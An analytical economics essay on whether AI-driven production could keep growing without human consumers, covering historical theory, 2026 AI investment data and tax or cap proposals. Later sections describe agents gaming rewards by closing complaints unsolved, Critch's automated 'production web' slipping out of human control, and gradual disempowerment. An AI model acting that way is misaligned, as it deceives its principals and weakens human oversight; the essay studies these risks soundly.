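Tugan-Baranovsky took the argument to its limit in a passage that Bukharin (1925) quotes at length in *Imperialism and the Accumulation of Capital*. He imagined that machines replace every worker except one, who keeps them all running. If the capitalists also choose to consume less, the economy produces more coal and iron each year and uses them to expand the production of coal and iron, until the minerals run out. He admitted that this might seem utter nonsense, but insisted that it was true.

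The revolutionary Rosa Luxemburg thought he had mistaken arithmetic for evidence. In *The Accumulation of Capital* (1913), she wrote that such accumulation could certainly go on forever, as long as the ink and paper did not run out. In the scheme, the coal industry expands to supply the iron industry, which expands to supply the makers of machines, who supply the makers of consumer goods, who feed the growing workforce in all four industries. She called this running in circles because the scheme did not identify the new consumers for whose sake production kept expanding.

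She also answered his evidence that industrial countries were devoting ever more of their work to means of production. She accepted this but thought it would happen in any society that became more productive, including a socialist one that produced only for human needs. She quoted the Marxist Karl Kautsky, who pointed out that peasants once grew flax and made it into linen themselves, whereas hundreds of firms now contribute to a single shirt, including the makers of rails and steam engines. Most of those firms never sell to a consumer, but they all depend on somebody wanting the shirt.

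Kautsky's example is a good reason not to read too much into sales between businesses, but it doesn't show that Tugan-Baranovsky's economy is impossible. Neither does the objection of Nikolai Bukharin, a leading Soviet theorist, who argued that there were only two possibilities. If the coal and iron eventually go into textile mills and breweries, the shops will fill with goods that nobody can buy, and the economy will collapse. If they go only into making more coal and iron, the last worker might as well do nothing. This second outcome would be pointless, but it could still happen. Bukharin conceded that such a closed circle could never suffer a general glut, since too much iron would mean too little coal.

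Tugan-Baranovsky showed that the arithmetic could work, but not why capitalists would keep investing. Past experience suggests they do not. Mao notes that the United States, the Soviet Union and China all had periods when investment and government spending drove growth, and that these periods ended. He thinks investment eventually stopped paying because higher productivity depended on people. A car raised output mainly by taking someone to work, so an economy that neglected its people would lose the source of its growth.

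A more ordinary explanation is that a worker can use only so many machines, so each additional one adds less. Both explanations depend on people being necessary for production, so they would be much weaker if AI could run the machines and invent better ones.

### Von Neumann's growth model

The mathematician John von Neumann formalized the circular economy in a paper he presented at Princeton in 1932. Its English translation, *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium* (von Neumann 1945), describes an economy in which firms make goods mostly from other goods. Workers consume only necessities, which the model treats as inputs, like fuel. All other income goes back into production. The model assumes the economy can get as much labour and as many natural resources as it needs.

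To see how the model works, suppose a steel company uses robots to mine ore. Each robot produces 4.5 tonnes of steel in a year and then wears out. A second company takes a year to turn 2 tonnes of steel into a robot. If a robot costs 3 tonnes of steel, both companies earn a return of 50 percent, because the steel company turns a robot worth 3 tonnes into 4.5 tonnes and the robot company turns 2 tonnes into a robot worth 3.

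| Start of year | Robots at the steel company | Tonnes of steel at the robot company |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 300 |
| 2 | 150 | 450 |
| 3 | 225 | 675 |

At the end of the first year, the steel company has 450 tonnes of steel and the robot company has 150 robots. They exchange everything they have made and start again on a larger scale. Each is the other's only customer. GDP, measured in tonnes of steel, is 300 in the first year and 450 in the second. It consists entirely of growth in the stocks of robots and steel.

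Both the growth rate and the rate of return are 50 percent. Von Neumann proved that, under his assumptions, the two rates are always equal and depend only on the available technology. If the technology were so poor that a robot produced less than 2 tonnes of steel, the two companies would shrink every year.

Consumers' tastes play no part in the model, which is one reason economists have disagreed about its value. Tjalling Koopmans called it "not very good economics". Kurz and Salvadori (2004), in *Von Neumann, the Classical Economists and Arrow–Debreu*, defend it as a return to an older tradition, in which wages were a cost of production like any other. They quote an 1815 letter in which David Ricardo wrote that "the demand for capital is infinite". Ricardo thought accumulation would slow only because food became more expensive to grow, which would push up wages. If robots did the work,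 the equivalent limit would be the cost of energy and minerals.

In 1960 Michio Morishima added spending by capitalists to the model, as HET Website's *Von Neumann System with Consumption* describes. If the owners of the two companies spent two-fifths of their profits on consumption, growth would fall from 50 to 30 percent a year, but it would still come from reinvested profit.

Von Neumann's model cannot explain why owners would reinvest everything beyond necessities, because he assumed that they do. But he worked out the consequences of that assumption far more precisely than Tugan-Baranovsky did.

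### The ascended economy

In *Ascended Economy?* (2016), on his blog Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander imagines how today's economy might turn into such a circle. He starts with a company that makes electric car batteries. Its inventor hopes to improve the world, its workers support their families, its chief executive wants a yacht, and its shareholders are saving for retirement. At the end of the chain, a mother drives her child to football practice.

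The company then replaces the inventor and the chief executive with algorithms and the workers with robots, because each change is profitable. An automated investment fund buys the shares. Finally, the company stops selling to car makers and instead supplies batteries for lorries that carry raw materials between other automated companies. If every company did the same, the economy could go on building mines, roads and factories, and might even reach other planets. Alexander calls the result "vast, incredibly efficient, and utterly pointless".

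He also describes a loop between a steel producer and a maker of mining robots, like the one above, but then argues against his own idea. The earliest companies had to sell to people because there were no other customers. Later companies could sell to those companies, and so on, but each existed because of a human want further along the chain. Nobody wants a closed loop of steel and robots, so nobody would pay to create one. People would also remain the "stockholders of last resort", because even if funds own companies and other funds own those funds, the chain of ownership has to end with a person.

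This argument explains well how companies begin, but is weaker on how they continue. A loop could start by serving people and go on after they had lost interest, if it paid for itself and nobody stopped it. Alexander imagines a hundred layers of companies between a mine and the nearest consumer. If each layer misreads the next one slightly, the mine could end up doing something that no person wants. His example of an accident is a book about fly genetics whose price rose above $20 million because two pricing algorithms kept reacting to each other. But a price on a website costs nothing to maintain. A loop of factories would use land and energy that other people would pay for, so its owners would have a strong reason to notice and sell.

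### Whether investment needs a consumer

Bukharin also caught Tugan-Baranovsky in a contradiction. Tugan-Baranovsky had elsewhere accepted the Austrian theory that means of production get their value from the consumer goods they help to make. On this theory, iron is something like an unfinished pair of boots, and iron used only to make more iron is worth nothing. By the same reasoning, the standard objection to an economy that runs on machine demand is that investment has value only because somebody will consume more later.

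In the model of machines that build machines, the objection is correct if the owners want 10 units a year and care about nothing else. They would pay nothing for a 26th machine, even though it could earn 40 percent a year, because they would have no use for the return.

But the growth stops only with real satiation, not just a ceiling on utility. The table shows how owners in the same economy would behave for different values of η, the elasticity of marginal utility, if they cared only about consumption and discounted the future by 3 percent a year.

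| η | Yearly growth of consumption and machines | Share of output that people consume |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 8% |
| 2 | 17% | 47% |
| 10 | 3% | 74% |
| Fixed wants | 0 | 80% |

When η is 2, utility has a ceiling, but a return of 40 percent is high enough that the owners keep investing and the economy grows by 17 percent a year. Trammell and Korinek prove a related result for machines that also keep improving, so that the return rises every year. Growth then speeds up without limit unless η also rises without limit, and quickly enough, as people consume more.

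In every row, people consume a constant share of output, so saving for later consumption can explain extremely fast growth but not a human share that falls from 20 percent to 12 percent and then towards zero. The owners would need another motive for that, or a reason to postpone consumption for a very long time. They might, for example, be saving for goods that nobody has invented yet. Until those goods arrived, an outsider could not distinguish their economy from one that built machines for no purpose.

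Owners may also reinvest because they value wealth itself, which would fit the low spending of rich households. An owner who has all the consumer goods he wants, but gets a little satisfaction from each extra machine he owns, will reinvest everything beyond his 10 units. The economy then follows the path from 100 machines to 231. Its machines serve a human want, although nobody ever consumes what they make. This motive might weaken if everyone had enough and wealth could no longer buy much, but wealth would still buy land, rank and influence.

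Rivalry can have the same effect even if nobody enjoys being rich. Suppose two hostile countries each have 50 machines, and each country's people want 5 units a year. Each country could manage with 12.5 machines. But if one cut back to that number while its rival kept reinvesting, the rival would have more than nine times as many machines after three years and could use them to make weapons. Neither dares to stop reinvesting, so together they also go from 100 machines to 231, although both would be better off if they could agree to stop.

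Altruism need not run out either. Forethought gives the example of an owner who believes that a unit of capital can create a happy artificial mind, and who values each one at a constant α. In a simplified version, her utility from spending x on herself and y on creating minds is

u = 10(1 − e^(−x)) + αy

If α is 0.1, she spends 4.6 on herself, because beyond that point another unit adds less than 0.1 to her own satisfaction. She spends the rest on the minds, which is about half of a budget of 10 and 99.5 percent of a budget of 1,000. If she is right about the minds, they benefit at the end of the chain instead of a human being.

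The objection fails most completely if AI systems can own property and have aims of their own. On Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander considers a philanthropist who sets up an automated charity to support mathematical research forever. He argues that such agents would matter only in proportion to the money they hold. If people held 99.9 percent of the money, the economy would still work almost entirely for people.

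But those proportions can change. Suppose all wealth earns 10 percent a year. People consume half their return, so their wealth grows 5 percent a year, while the automated charity reinvests all its return and grows 10 percent. A charity that began with 0.1 percent of the world's wealth would own half of it after about 150 years. If it then started to spend, half the economy's output could go to mathematics, even if no living person wanted any more of it. The charity would have to keep its property all that time, though, and governments could tax it, limit its life or close it down.

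## How much demand machines create today

People and companies pay for everything that machines use today. Most of this spending that economists can measure is investment in data centres, their chips, and software. The data are much worse on the computing that programs use, and worst on what AI agents buy.

### Spending on data centres and chips

American statistics have no separate category for AI, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026), so economists infer the total from broader categories. Jason Furman's *The AI Boom’s Two Engines* (2026) adds up data centres, computers and communications equipment. Wachter and Wachter's *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (2026) instead uses the accounts of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. 财联社's *事关AI支出激增影响，高盛：多头和空头都判断错了* (2026) reports a separate estimate by Goldman Sachs.

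| What the estimate covers | Yearly spending | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| All data centres, computers and communications equipment (Furman) | $840 billion | 2.5% |
| The part of this above its 2015–2022 trend (Furman) | about $440 billion | 1.3% |
| Five firms' capital spending, 2026 forecast (Wachter and Wachter) | $755 billion | 2.4% |
| AI investment in 2026 (Goldman Sachs) | nearly $600 billion | almost 2% |

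The first row includes ordinary office laptops, so the second is a better guide to the size of the boom. The third includes the five firms' spending abroad and some warehouses and offices. Spending has grown very fast by all three measures. The five firms' spending rose from $150 billion in 2023 to $381 billion in 2025. For comparison, investment in telecommunications peaked at about 1.5 percent of GDP in the late 1990s.

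In the third quarter of 2026, US investment in information processing equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4 percent and investment in software at 9.6 percent, according to the first official estimate (Wiseman 2026, *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*). The Bureau of Economic Analysis later raised its estimate of overall growth that quarter by 0.9 percentage points, partly because investment was higher than it had first estimated.

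### Why imported chips must be subtracted

Suppose a company builds a data centre for 100, spending 75 on imported servers and 25 on American builders and materials. Investment rises by 100 and imports rise by 75, so US GDP rises by 25. Subtracting imports only removes the foreign production counted in investment.

Imports of AI equipment are subtracted in calculating GDP, but most of the same equipment is also added as investment. Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026) considers only the imports. It reports an estimate that they took about 1.5 percentage points off American growth in the third quarter, and concludes that AI investment is holding growth back. In Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), the economist Menzie Chinn compares the imports with the investment for that quarter and finds that they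 roughly cancel out, although this leaves out the construction of data centres.

Estimates for earlier periods are higher. *AI軍備競賽推升美國經濟 高盛示警通膨恐推高0.5個百分點* (吳, 2026) reports that the Congressional Research Service put AI investment's contribution to growth at one percentage point in the second quarter of 2025 and 0.7 points in the first quarter of 2026. Wachter and Wachter cite an estimate of about a fifth of the 2.2 percent growth in the year to the end of 2025, or 0.4 points. Timing may explain some of these differences. Kommersant reports that companies hurried to import equipment before a tariff took effect in December 2026. Servers in a warehouse count as inventories, so comparing imports with equipment spending can understate AI's contribution when companies import early.

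Furman estimates the effect over the whole boom. He assumes that 75 percent of the extra spending goes on imports, with a share of about 90 percent for computers but only 10 percent for construction. The extra spending equals 1.3 percent of GDP, so American producers receive about 0.3 percent of GDP. They would receive 0.5 percent if the import share were 60 percent, and only 0.1 percent if it were 90 percent. Furman then runs the spending through the Federal Reserve's model of the economy, which allows for higher interest rates and for extra spending by people whose incomes rise. GDP in the model is still only about 0.3 percent higher than it would have been without the boom.

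When he added the rise in share prices that accompanied the boom, the effect doubled to 0.6 percent. So about half of AI's effect on American demand comes from households that feel richer and buy more. Econbrowser's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026) cites a similar finding from the economists Bigot and Espic, who attribute about half of the growth in American consumption in 2025 to higher share prices.

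Some machine demand has also replaced other investment. Private investment excluding data centres, computers and communications equipment fell from 16.8 percent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 percent. In *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, Baker (2026) attributes this to AI drawing construction workers and other resources away from the rest of the economy. Goldman Sachs finds only limited signs of such a shift, because data centres expanded just as construction of subsidised factories slowed.

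The full $840 billion or $755 billion is a better measure of machine demand than what remains after subtracting imports, because a server that Americans import still adds to world output.

### What the spending implies about expected growth

Firms that invest this much presumably expect to earn it back. Wachter and Wachter use this assumption to calculate how much more productive the five firms must believe AI has become. In 2022 the firms invested $155 billion. If that only replaced worn-out equipment, and a quarter wears out each year, they owned about $620 billion of equipment. Between 2024 and 2027 they are set to invest about $2,450 billion.

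In the model, firms want capital in proportion to its productivity. A 2.7-fold jump in productivity would justify this spending:

| Use of the money | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Replacing one year's wear on the old stock | 155 |
| Expanding the stock from 620 to about 1,670 | 1,050 |
| Replacing three years' wear on the larger stock | 1,250 |
| Total | 2,455 |

This jump would eventually add about 5 percent to GDP. Wachter and Wachter then allow for further jumps of the same size, with a 50 percent chance of a jump in 2029 and the same chance in 2030.

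| Further jumps | Probability | Added to GDP | AI's share of output | Yearly AI investment afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 5% | 8% | $441 billion |
| One | 50% | 20% | 19% | $1,186 billion |
| Two | 25% | 58% | 39% | $3,192 billion |

The investment data support only the first row. Wachter and Wachter chose the 50 percent chances to represent maximum uncertainty and did not infer them from firms' spending. Even the first row depends on an estimate of $1,090 billion for 2027, and none of the five firms has issued a formal forecast for that year.

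The first row also shows that machine demand could fall quickly. Once firms finish expanding, they only replace what wears out, so investment drops to $441 billion a year, far below the 2026 forecast, even if AI has become 2.7 times as productive. Investment stays at today's level only if firms keep finding reasons to expand.

The firms could also be wrong. Wachter and Wachter mention the fibre-optic cables that companies built in the late 1990s for customers who did not arrive. Firms may overinvest, too, because each hopes to win a market that they cannot all win. According to 吳, a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements estimates that AI investment may be 1.5 times the efficient level.

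In the calculation, AI's yearly output rises from $870 billion to $2.34 trillion by the end of 2027. The increase equals about 7 percent of what American households spend in a year. The model assumes someone buys the extra output but doesn't specify whether the buyers are people, ordinary businesses or other AI companies.

### Computing that programs use

Once a data centre is running, somebody has to pay for its computing. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, by Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), lists three uses for that computing: research experiments, training new models, and inference, which means running finished models. AI laboratories do the research and training so they can sell better models later. Inference mostly serves customers now, although laboratories also run models for their own work.

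Customers can use an AI model by typing into an app or by having a program send requests through an application programming interface (API). In a September 2025 comparison of the two for its Claude models, the AI laboratory Anthropic classified 77 percent of API exchanges as automation, in which the user hands over a whole task, compared with about half of the conversations in its app. These figures don't measure the share of use that came from machines, because an API request may begin with a person pressing a button in another company's app, and a person typing in Anthropic's app can also hand over a whole task.

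A rising share of automated requests is weak evidence that machines have become customers in their own right. Suppose an accountant asks an agent to check 300 invoices, and it sends one request to a model for each. Machines then make 300 of the 301 requests, or more than 99 percent. If she pasted in each invoice herself, they would make none, though the work would be the same and serve the same client.

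### What agents may buy

Some agents can also spend money. Fortune reported in December 2026 that OpenAI's agents, Dots, can make purchases through any account a user connects. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for Muse, Meta's competing agent. That figure does not measure how much the agents buy.

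When Dots buy a plane ticket for a user with the user's money, the ticket is household consumption, just as if the user had booked it. Agents might raise spending by finding things their users would have missed, or lower it by finding better prices. The user decides which accounts to connect, and the user's funds limit what the agent can spend.

There are no official figures for payments between agents, and private counts can be misleading. In 2025 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase launched x402, a system that lets programs pay for data or web pages with digital dollars. Much of the jump in its use that October came from speculators buying a new joke token called PING. A useful count would exclude speculation, tests and transfers between accounts with the same owner.

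### AI companies that finance one another

AI companies also invest in their own customers. In November 2025, the chip maker Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion. Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing on Nvidia chips from Microsoft's cloud service.

Suppose Nvidia invests the full $10 billion in Anthropic, Anthropic pays it to Microsoft for computing, and Microsoft uses it to buy Nvidia's chips. Nvidia then has its $10 billion back, which it reports as sales, and has in effect exchanged chips for a stake in Anthropic. That stake may be worth more than the chips if Anthropic finds enough paying customers, but otherwise Nvidia will have received little for them.

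Their investments could cover at most half of Anthropic's $30 billion purchase. The rest has to come from customers or other investors. For example, if a household pays $20 for an app that runs on Claude, the app's maker might pay Anthropic $12 of it, and Anthropic might pay Microsoft $8. All three companies' sales then depend on the household's purchase.

In 2025 Anthropic got about 80 percent of its revenue from businesses with customers of their own, such as banks, law firms, and makers of coding tools that resold access to its models. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that about 70 percent of OpenAI's recurring revenue came from people paying for ChatGPT. Neither figure separates out governments.

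Supplier financing of customers funds only part of the boom. Goldman Sachs finds that the largest cloud companies paid for most of their AI investment by buying back fewer of their shares. That money came largely from older businesses such as advertising, online shopping and office software, whose customers are mostly people and ordinary firms. The greater danger lies in the sales the cloud companies expect. Wachter and Wachter base their 2027 estimate for Amazon partly on commitments by OpenAI and Anthropic to use its chips. If those two laboratories' customers do not spend enough, Amazon may have built data centres for buyers who cannot pay.

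### Whether any of this demand is independent of people

Carollo and colleagues attribute the investment in data centres to current and expected demand for AI services. People, governments and firms buy these services, and most of the firms ultimately sell to people. Research and training come closest to machines building machines, because laboratories use computing to create models that may need even more computing. But investors pay for this work mainly because they expect somebody to buy the results.

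Some owners may have motives other than profit. A founder who wants to build the world's most capable AI, whether or not it makes money, buys the same chips as one who wants a profit, and spending figures don't show the buyer's motive. So no one has measured any demand that is clearly independent of expected human purchases.

Since these purchases are only expected, the spending could continue for years before customers buy enough to justify it, or stop before they do. In Furman's simulation, an end to the data centre boom and the loss of the related gains in share prices would take about half a percentage point off American growth in the next year and a quarter of a point in the year after. That would not cause a recession in the United States, partly because much of the lost production would be in the countries that make the chips.

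## Whether growth would shift from human wants to machine demand

Today's spending on AI depends on the expectation that people will buy the results. If people eventually had all they wanted, growth could continue only if machine demand replaced those purchases. The argument that machine demand would replace them depends on four premises, all of which must be true.

| Premise | What supports it | Where it can fail |
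|---|---|---|
| People come to want little more | Demand for light has slowed and calories have levelled off in rich countries, and the very rich consume little of their wealth | New goods can raise the utility ceiling, and surveys have found no level of spending that nobody exceeds |
| AI keeps adding capacity | Machines that build machines would not have to wait for workers | Energy or minerals may run short, or investors may stop paying for capacity they don't need |
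| Something other than human consumption directs that capacity | Firms and states compete, and some owners want wealth for its own sake | Machines that only fill orders stop when the orders stop |
| Nothing stops it | People whose work nobody needs may lose influence | Owners can consume or give away their wealth, and voters can tax and regulate |

If people kept wanting more, the economy could still grow very fast, but the machines would be working for them.

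*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of scenarios in which people gradually lose control to AI, points out that these scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress. That assumption needs defending here, because AI does not add capacity automatically. Each new data centre needs land, energy and chips, and a company that expects no extra sales would normally not build one, so idle machines are mainly a danger for an economy that has already built too many.

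### Whose wishes the machines would follow

AI researchers call a system aligned when it does what somebody intends, but people can intend different things. Suppose AI runs a furniture company whose customers all have enough chairs. If it follows customers' orders, it stops making chairs. If it follows its owner's instructions, it might close the factory or build more, depending on what she wants. If it does what people would choose after careful thought, it might make wheelchairs for those who cannot pay. If it maximises profit, it might advertise to make people dissatisfied with their old chairs, or start selling to other companies.

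In *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy*, McAllester (2026) works out what happens when an economy run entirely by machines follows customers' orders. He uses a production-planning method that the Soviet economist Leonid Kantorovich developed in 1939. The machines try to maximise total consumption, with each good weighted by the price consumers pay for it. Goods that only producers use, such as engines, add nothing to this total, but they still have a "shadow price", which reflects how much they help to make things that people buy. Under the best plan, every process in use breaks even at these prices and no unused process would make a profit.

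If a car sells for 30 and takes one engine and steel worth 10, the engine's shadow price is 20. Once people have all the cars they want, another car is worth nothing, so another engine is too. Making robots and steel only to produce more robots and steel would earn nothing, and would lose money if it used land that people wanted for something else. Any machines beyond those needed to serve people would stand idle.

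McAllester's model covers a single moment, so it leaves out saving for future wants. He also acknowledges that rich people's purchases count for more than poor people's, and suggests that purchases would reflect human values better if everyone had the same basic income.

Machines could also waste resources while appearing to fill orders. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that AI agents will be able to do far more than people have time to check. An agent rewarded for closing complaints, for example, might close them without solving anything. Companies have a reason to use unchecked agents because they keep the savings while other people bear much of the risk. The paper warns that this could lead to a "Hollow Economy", with high measured output and little real benefit. But customers who notice that they are getting nothing will stop paying, so the argument explains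 waste in a growing economy better than it explains growth that no longer needs customers.

Once people's material wants were satisfied, an economy that produced only what they ordered would stop growing. Pressure to expand would then have to come from rival firms or states, from owners, or from the AI systems themselves.

### Companies that compete

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch describes how competition might keep production growing. In his story, companies buy software that advises managers and later let it replace the managers, because companies that automate less fall behind. Automated companies in materials, property, construction and utilities begin trading with one another. Together with robotic manufacturers, they form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it.

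Each company in the web roughly tries to maximise production in its industry. People get plenty of cheap goods, so regulators who judge companies by their effect on consumers find no harm to act on. People depend on the web too much to shut it down by the time they realise that the companies are not serving them. Eventually the web uses up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need to survive.

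Critch argues this outcome does not depend on any particular company. He retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks keeping up with automation instead of falling behind, and both versions end the same way. He therefore thinks fixing individual AI systems may not be enough, and people may also need to reduce the pressure to compete.

Competition explains why companies would automate, but not why they would keep expanding once customers had enough. A furniture company that builds a factory for unwanted chairs loses money. A fully automated company can be as efficient as its rivals and still pay its profits to shareholders to spend as they like. In Critch's story, the companies keep producing because their software learned behavior that was profitable early on and no longer matches what people want, so the story depends on a failure of alignment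 as well as competition.

Such a failure could develop slowly. A board that reviews every large decision may lose deals to faster rivals, so it reviews fewer. Every board might prefer that all of them slow down, but none wants to do it first. Even so, shareholders who received nothing for years would have a strong reason to step in, and they could do so as long as the software still followed their instructions.

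### Countries that compete

Countries have a better reason than companies to expand without customers, because a country that falls behind may lose a war. They may also compete to attract companies. In one version of Critch's story, countries with loose rules attract the automated companies and boom, while stricter countries either relax their rules or lose importance.

This pressure is dangerous for people if looking after them puts a country at a serious disadvantage. Suppose that, in the earlier example of two rival countries with 50 machines each, one sets aside 5 units a year for its people and the other nothing. After ten years the first has about three-quarters as many machines as its rival, and the ratio then hardly changes, because a fixed 5 units soon becomes a negligible share of output.

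If its people instead took 5 percent of output every year, the country would keep falling behind its rival, with about 70 percent as many machines after 20 years and about 40 percent after 50. So a country can provide for people with limited wants and still compete fairly well.

If the larger army nearly always wins, a country with even a quarter fewer machines than its rival could lose a war because of the gap. Forethought expects military spending to take an ever larger share of the economy in that case. Rivalry between countries is a more convincing source of growth without consumers than competition between companies, because it doesn't depend on owners making a mistake or on software acting against their instructions. The rivalry could end if the countries agreed to stop and could inspect each other's factories.

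### Owners and AI systems that want more

Owners could also keep the economy growing by telling their machines to expand. *Public finance in the age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) describes a scenario, not a forecast, in which a few people own the AI industry, already consume nearly as much as they want, and reinvest nearly everything the industry earns. This is plausible because many rich households accumulate far more than they spend, perhaps partly for status. But their heirs may prefer to give the money away.

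AI systems might also expand for their own purposes, since more resources would help with almost any goal. *AI Agent Economics* (2026) reports experiments in which AI agents with no economic instructions still produced things, traded, and negotiated access to opportunities. But the experimenters had limited the agents' resources and made them need energy to keep running, so the results are better evidence that AI systems can run an economy among themselves than that they would want it to grow.

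People might gain little from such an economy. *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (2026) presents a model in which two agents trade in the long run only if each can at least double its marginal utility by buying from the other. In some outcomes, the more powerful AI agents provide no utility to the less capable ones. But real machines would still need land and energy, which now belong to people and governments, so they would have to deal with those owners.

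### How people might lose the power to stop it

In 2025 Kulveit and co-authors introduced the term "gradual disempowerment" for a loss of human influence that happens without a sudden AI takeover. Governments and companies look after people partly because they need people's work. If AI did that work, governments would have less reason to represent their citizens. They could also use AI to shape culture and opinion, making it harder for citizens to organise against them. This loss of influence would not by itself cause economic growth, but it could take power away from people who would otherwise stop that growth.

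Tax revenue shows how far governments might come to depend on someone other than workers. Korinek and Lockwood calculate the most that a government could raise by taxing wages, as a share of output:

maximum revenue = labour share / (1 + ε × labour share)

ε is the percentage by which people work more when their take-home pay per hour rises by one percent. If ε is 0.5, a government could raise up to 46 percent of output when workers receive 60 percent of income, but less than 5 percent of output when workers receive 5 percent of income. In the second case, the government would depend on the owners of AI for most of its money.

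A government that does not need its citizens' work can still serve them. Norway earns a large income from oil and has remained a democracy. People would also keep their votes and shares while AI was taking over their jobs. Politicians could win elections by promising to spend less on data centres and more on hospitals, and shareholders could demand higher dividends. Everyone would lose control only if voters and shareholders both failed to prevent it, or if AI systems stopped following instructions. It is easier to see how power could end up with a few owners or officials than how humans could lose it altogether. If a few people did hold power, growth would continue only if they wanted it to.

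### Human aims that may have no limit

Some of what looks like machine demand could serve human aims that are very hard to satisfy. Forethought's examples include longer life, research into new goods, philanthropy, and changes to the brain that would let people experience more wellbeing in the same time.

Suppose a person's utility in a year is 10(1 − e^(−x)), where x is their consumption. If they consume 5 units a year, they get 9.93 of a possible 10. Doubling their consumption for the next fifty years would add only 3.3 to their total utility, but one more year of life would add 9.9. They might therefore spend nearly all of a very large income on medical research, if it had a reasonable chance of success.

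Research into new goods could also absorb most of an economy's output. Suppose the ceiling N in the earlier formula for new goods, u = N(1 − e^(−x/N)), is the square root of research spending, so each new good costs more to invent than the last. The table shows the division of output that gives people the highest utility.

| Total output | Share spent on research | Utility as a share of the ceiling |
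|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 40% | 78% |
| 132 | 76% | 96% |
| 10,500 | 95% | 99.5% |

As output grows, people get closer to having enough of every existing good, and research takes up a growing share of the economy. Forethought argues that this share would rise towards 100 percent if doubling investment less than doubled the range of goods. Such an economy would make very little for consumers, even though all its research would be aimed at developing things for people to enjoy.

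Philanthropy also has no obvious limit. The owner in the earlier example, for instance, kept creating happy artificial minds. Forethought adds that once machines could build machines unaided, one such person who accumulated enough capital could drive capital's share of income towards 100 percent.

Growth of this kind would still serve human values, but perhaps those of very few people. Others might want the same land and energy for something else. If the artificial minds turned out to feel nothing, the owner would have built what she wanted without benefiting anyone else.

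### Taxing consumption first, then AI

Korinek and Lockwood propose changing the tax system in two stages. In the first, while people still consume most of what the economy produces, governments would shift from taxing wages toward taxing consumption. A constant consumption tax can raise money without discouraging saving. If the tax is 25 percent, someone with $125 can buy goods worth $100 today. If they invest the money until it doubles, they can buy goods worth $200, so the tax does not change the reward for waiting. Growth would continue much as before, and the government could share the revenue equally. To raise as much as all American taxes do now, the rate would need to be about 37.5 percent. At much higher rates, evasion would become a serious problem.

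A consumption tax raises little if owners reinvest nearly everything. In that case, Korinek and Lockwood would tax AI capital itself. In their model, an AI system owns all the capital and uses some of the output for its own purposes, while people live on the tax revenue. A higher tax gives people more today but leaves less capital to grow.

The table applies their formula to capital of 100 that would grow 20 percent a year without the tax, assuming people discount the future by about 4 percent a year. The rates in the first two rows are their own examples. In the third row, marginal utility falls so quickly that people are close to satiation.

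| η | Best tax rate | Yearly growth of capital | People's consumption in year 1 | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 15.2% | 5 | 81 |
| 2 | 11% | 7.3% | 13 | 52 |
| 10 | 15% | 1.4% | 19 | 25 |

The tax takes a share of the capital itself as well as the profit, so even the 4 percent rate takes about a quarter of each year's growth. When η is high, people gain little from being much richer later, so the government takes more now and accepts slower growth. If people wanted only a fixed amount, the government could collect just that amount and would have no reason to want the remaining capital to grow for their sake.

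One country would struggle to maintain the tax alone. After 20 years at the 4 percent rate, the country would have only 44 percent as much capital as an otherwise identical rival without the tax. Governments would also need enough power to collect it from AI companies, or from AI systems that might control most of the world's wealth. That is another argument for starting a public investment fund before governments have to rely on this tax.

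### Limiting growth directly

In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) propose changing the economy's goal instead. They belong to the post-growth movement, whose members want rich countries to stop pursuing higher GDP and concentrate on wellbeing, equality and the environment. They argue that AI is unlikely to serve people well if companies develop it in an economy built around endless growth. They want AI systems to "satisfice", or meet several needs well enough without pushing any single goal to an extreme.

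Some of the proposals from O'Neill and colleagues would limit machine demand directly. If every machine needed one unit of electricity and the government capped the supply at 100, the economy could run at most 100 machines. Output could then grow only if each machine made more from the same electricity. Limits on personal wealth would weaken owners' reasons to accumulate. Turning AI laboratories into non-profits would remove the pressure from shareholders, though staff who believed in their research might still want to expand. O'Neill and colleagues also favour AI tools that people control over agents that act on their own, which could slow growth by keeping people involved in more decisions.

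Some of their arguments are weak. They write that extra income does not significantly improve wellbeing once people's needs are met, but the largest surveys show no general plateau in happiness. They also argue that developing AI in a growth-oriented economy would amount to training it to pursue exponential growth. But companies mostly train AI to do tasks customers will pay for, and a system can do those tasks well without pursuing economic growth.

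A cap on electricity or computing would also restrict useful and useless projects alike. A laboratory looking for a cancer treatment would have to compete for electricity with a factory making robots that nobody needed. O'Neill and colleagues would add taxes on environmental damage, so that projects using a lot of resources would go ahead only if their benefits covered the cost. But the projects that could pay would not always be the ones that helped people most, particularly if a few owners held most of the money.

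Caps would have the same problem as a tax on AI capital, since a country that limited its machines could fall behind a rival that did not. O'Neill and colleagues suggest that countries could develop AI together in an institution modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. That could reduce the pressure to compete, but only if its members did not also run larger programmes of their own.
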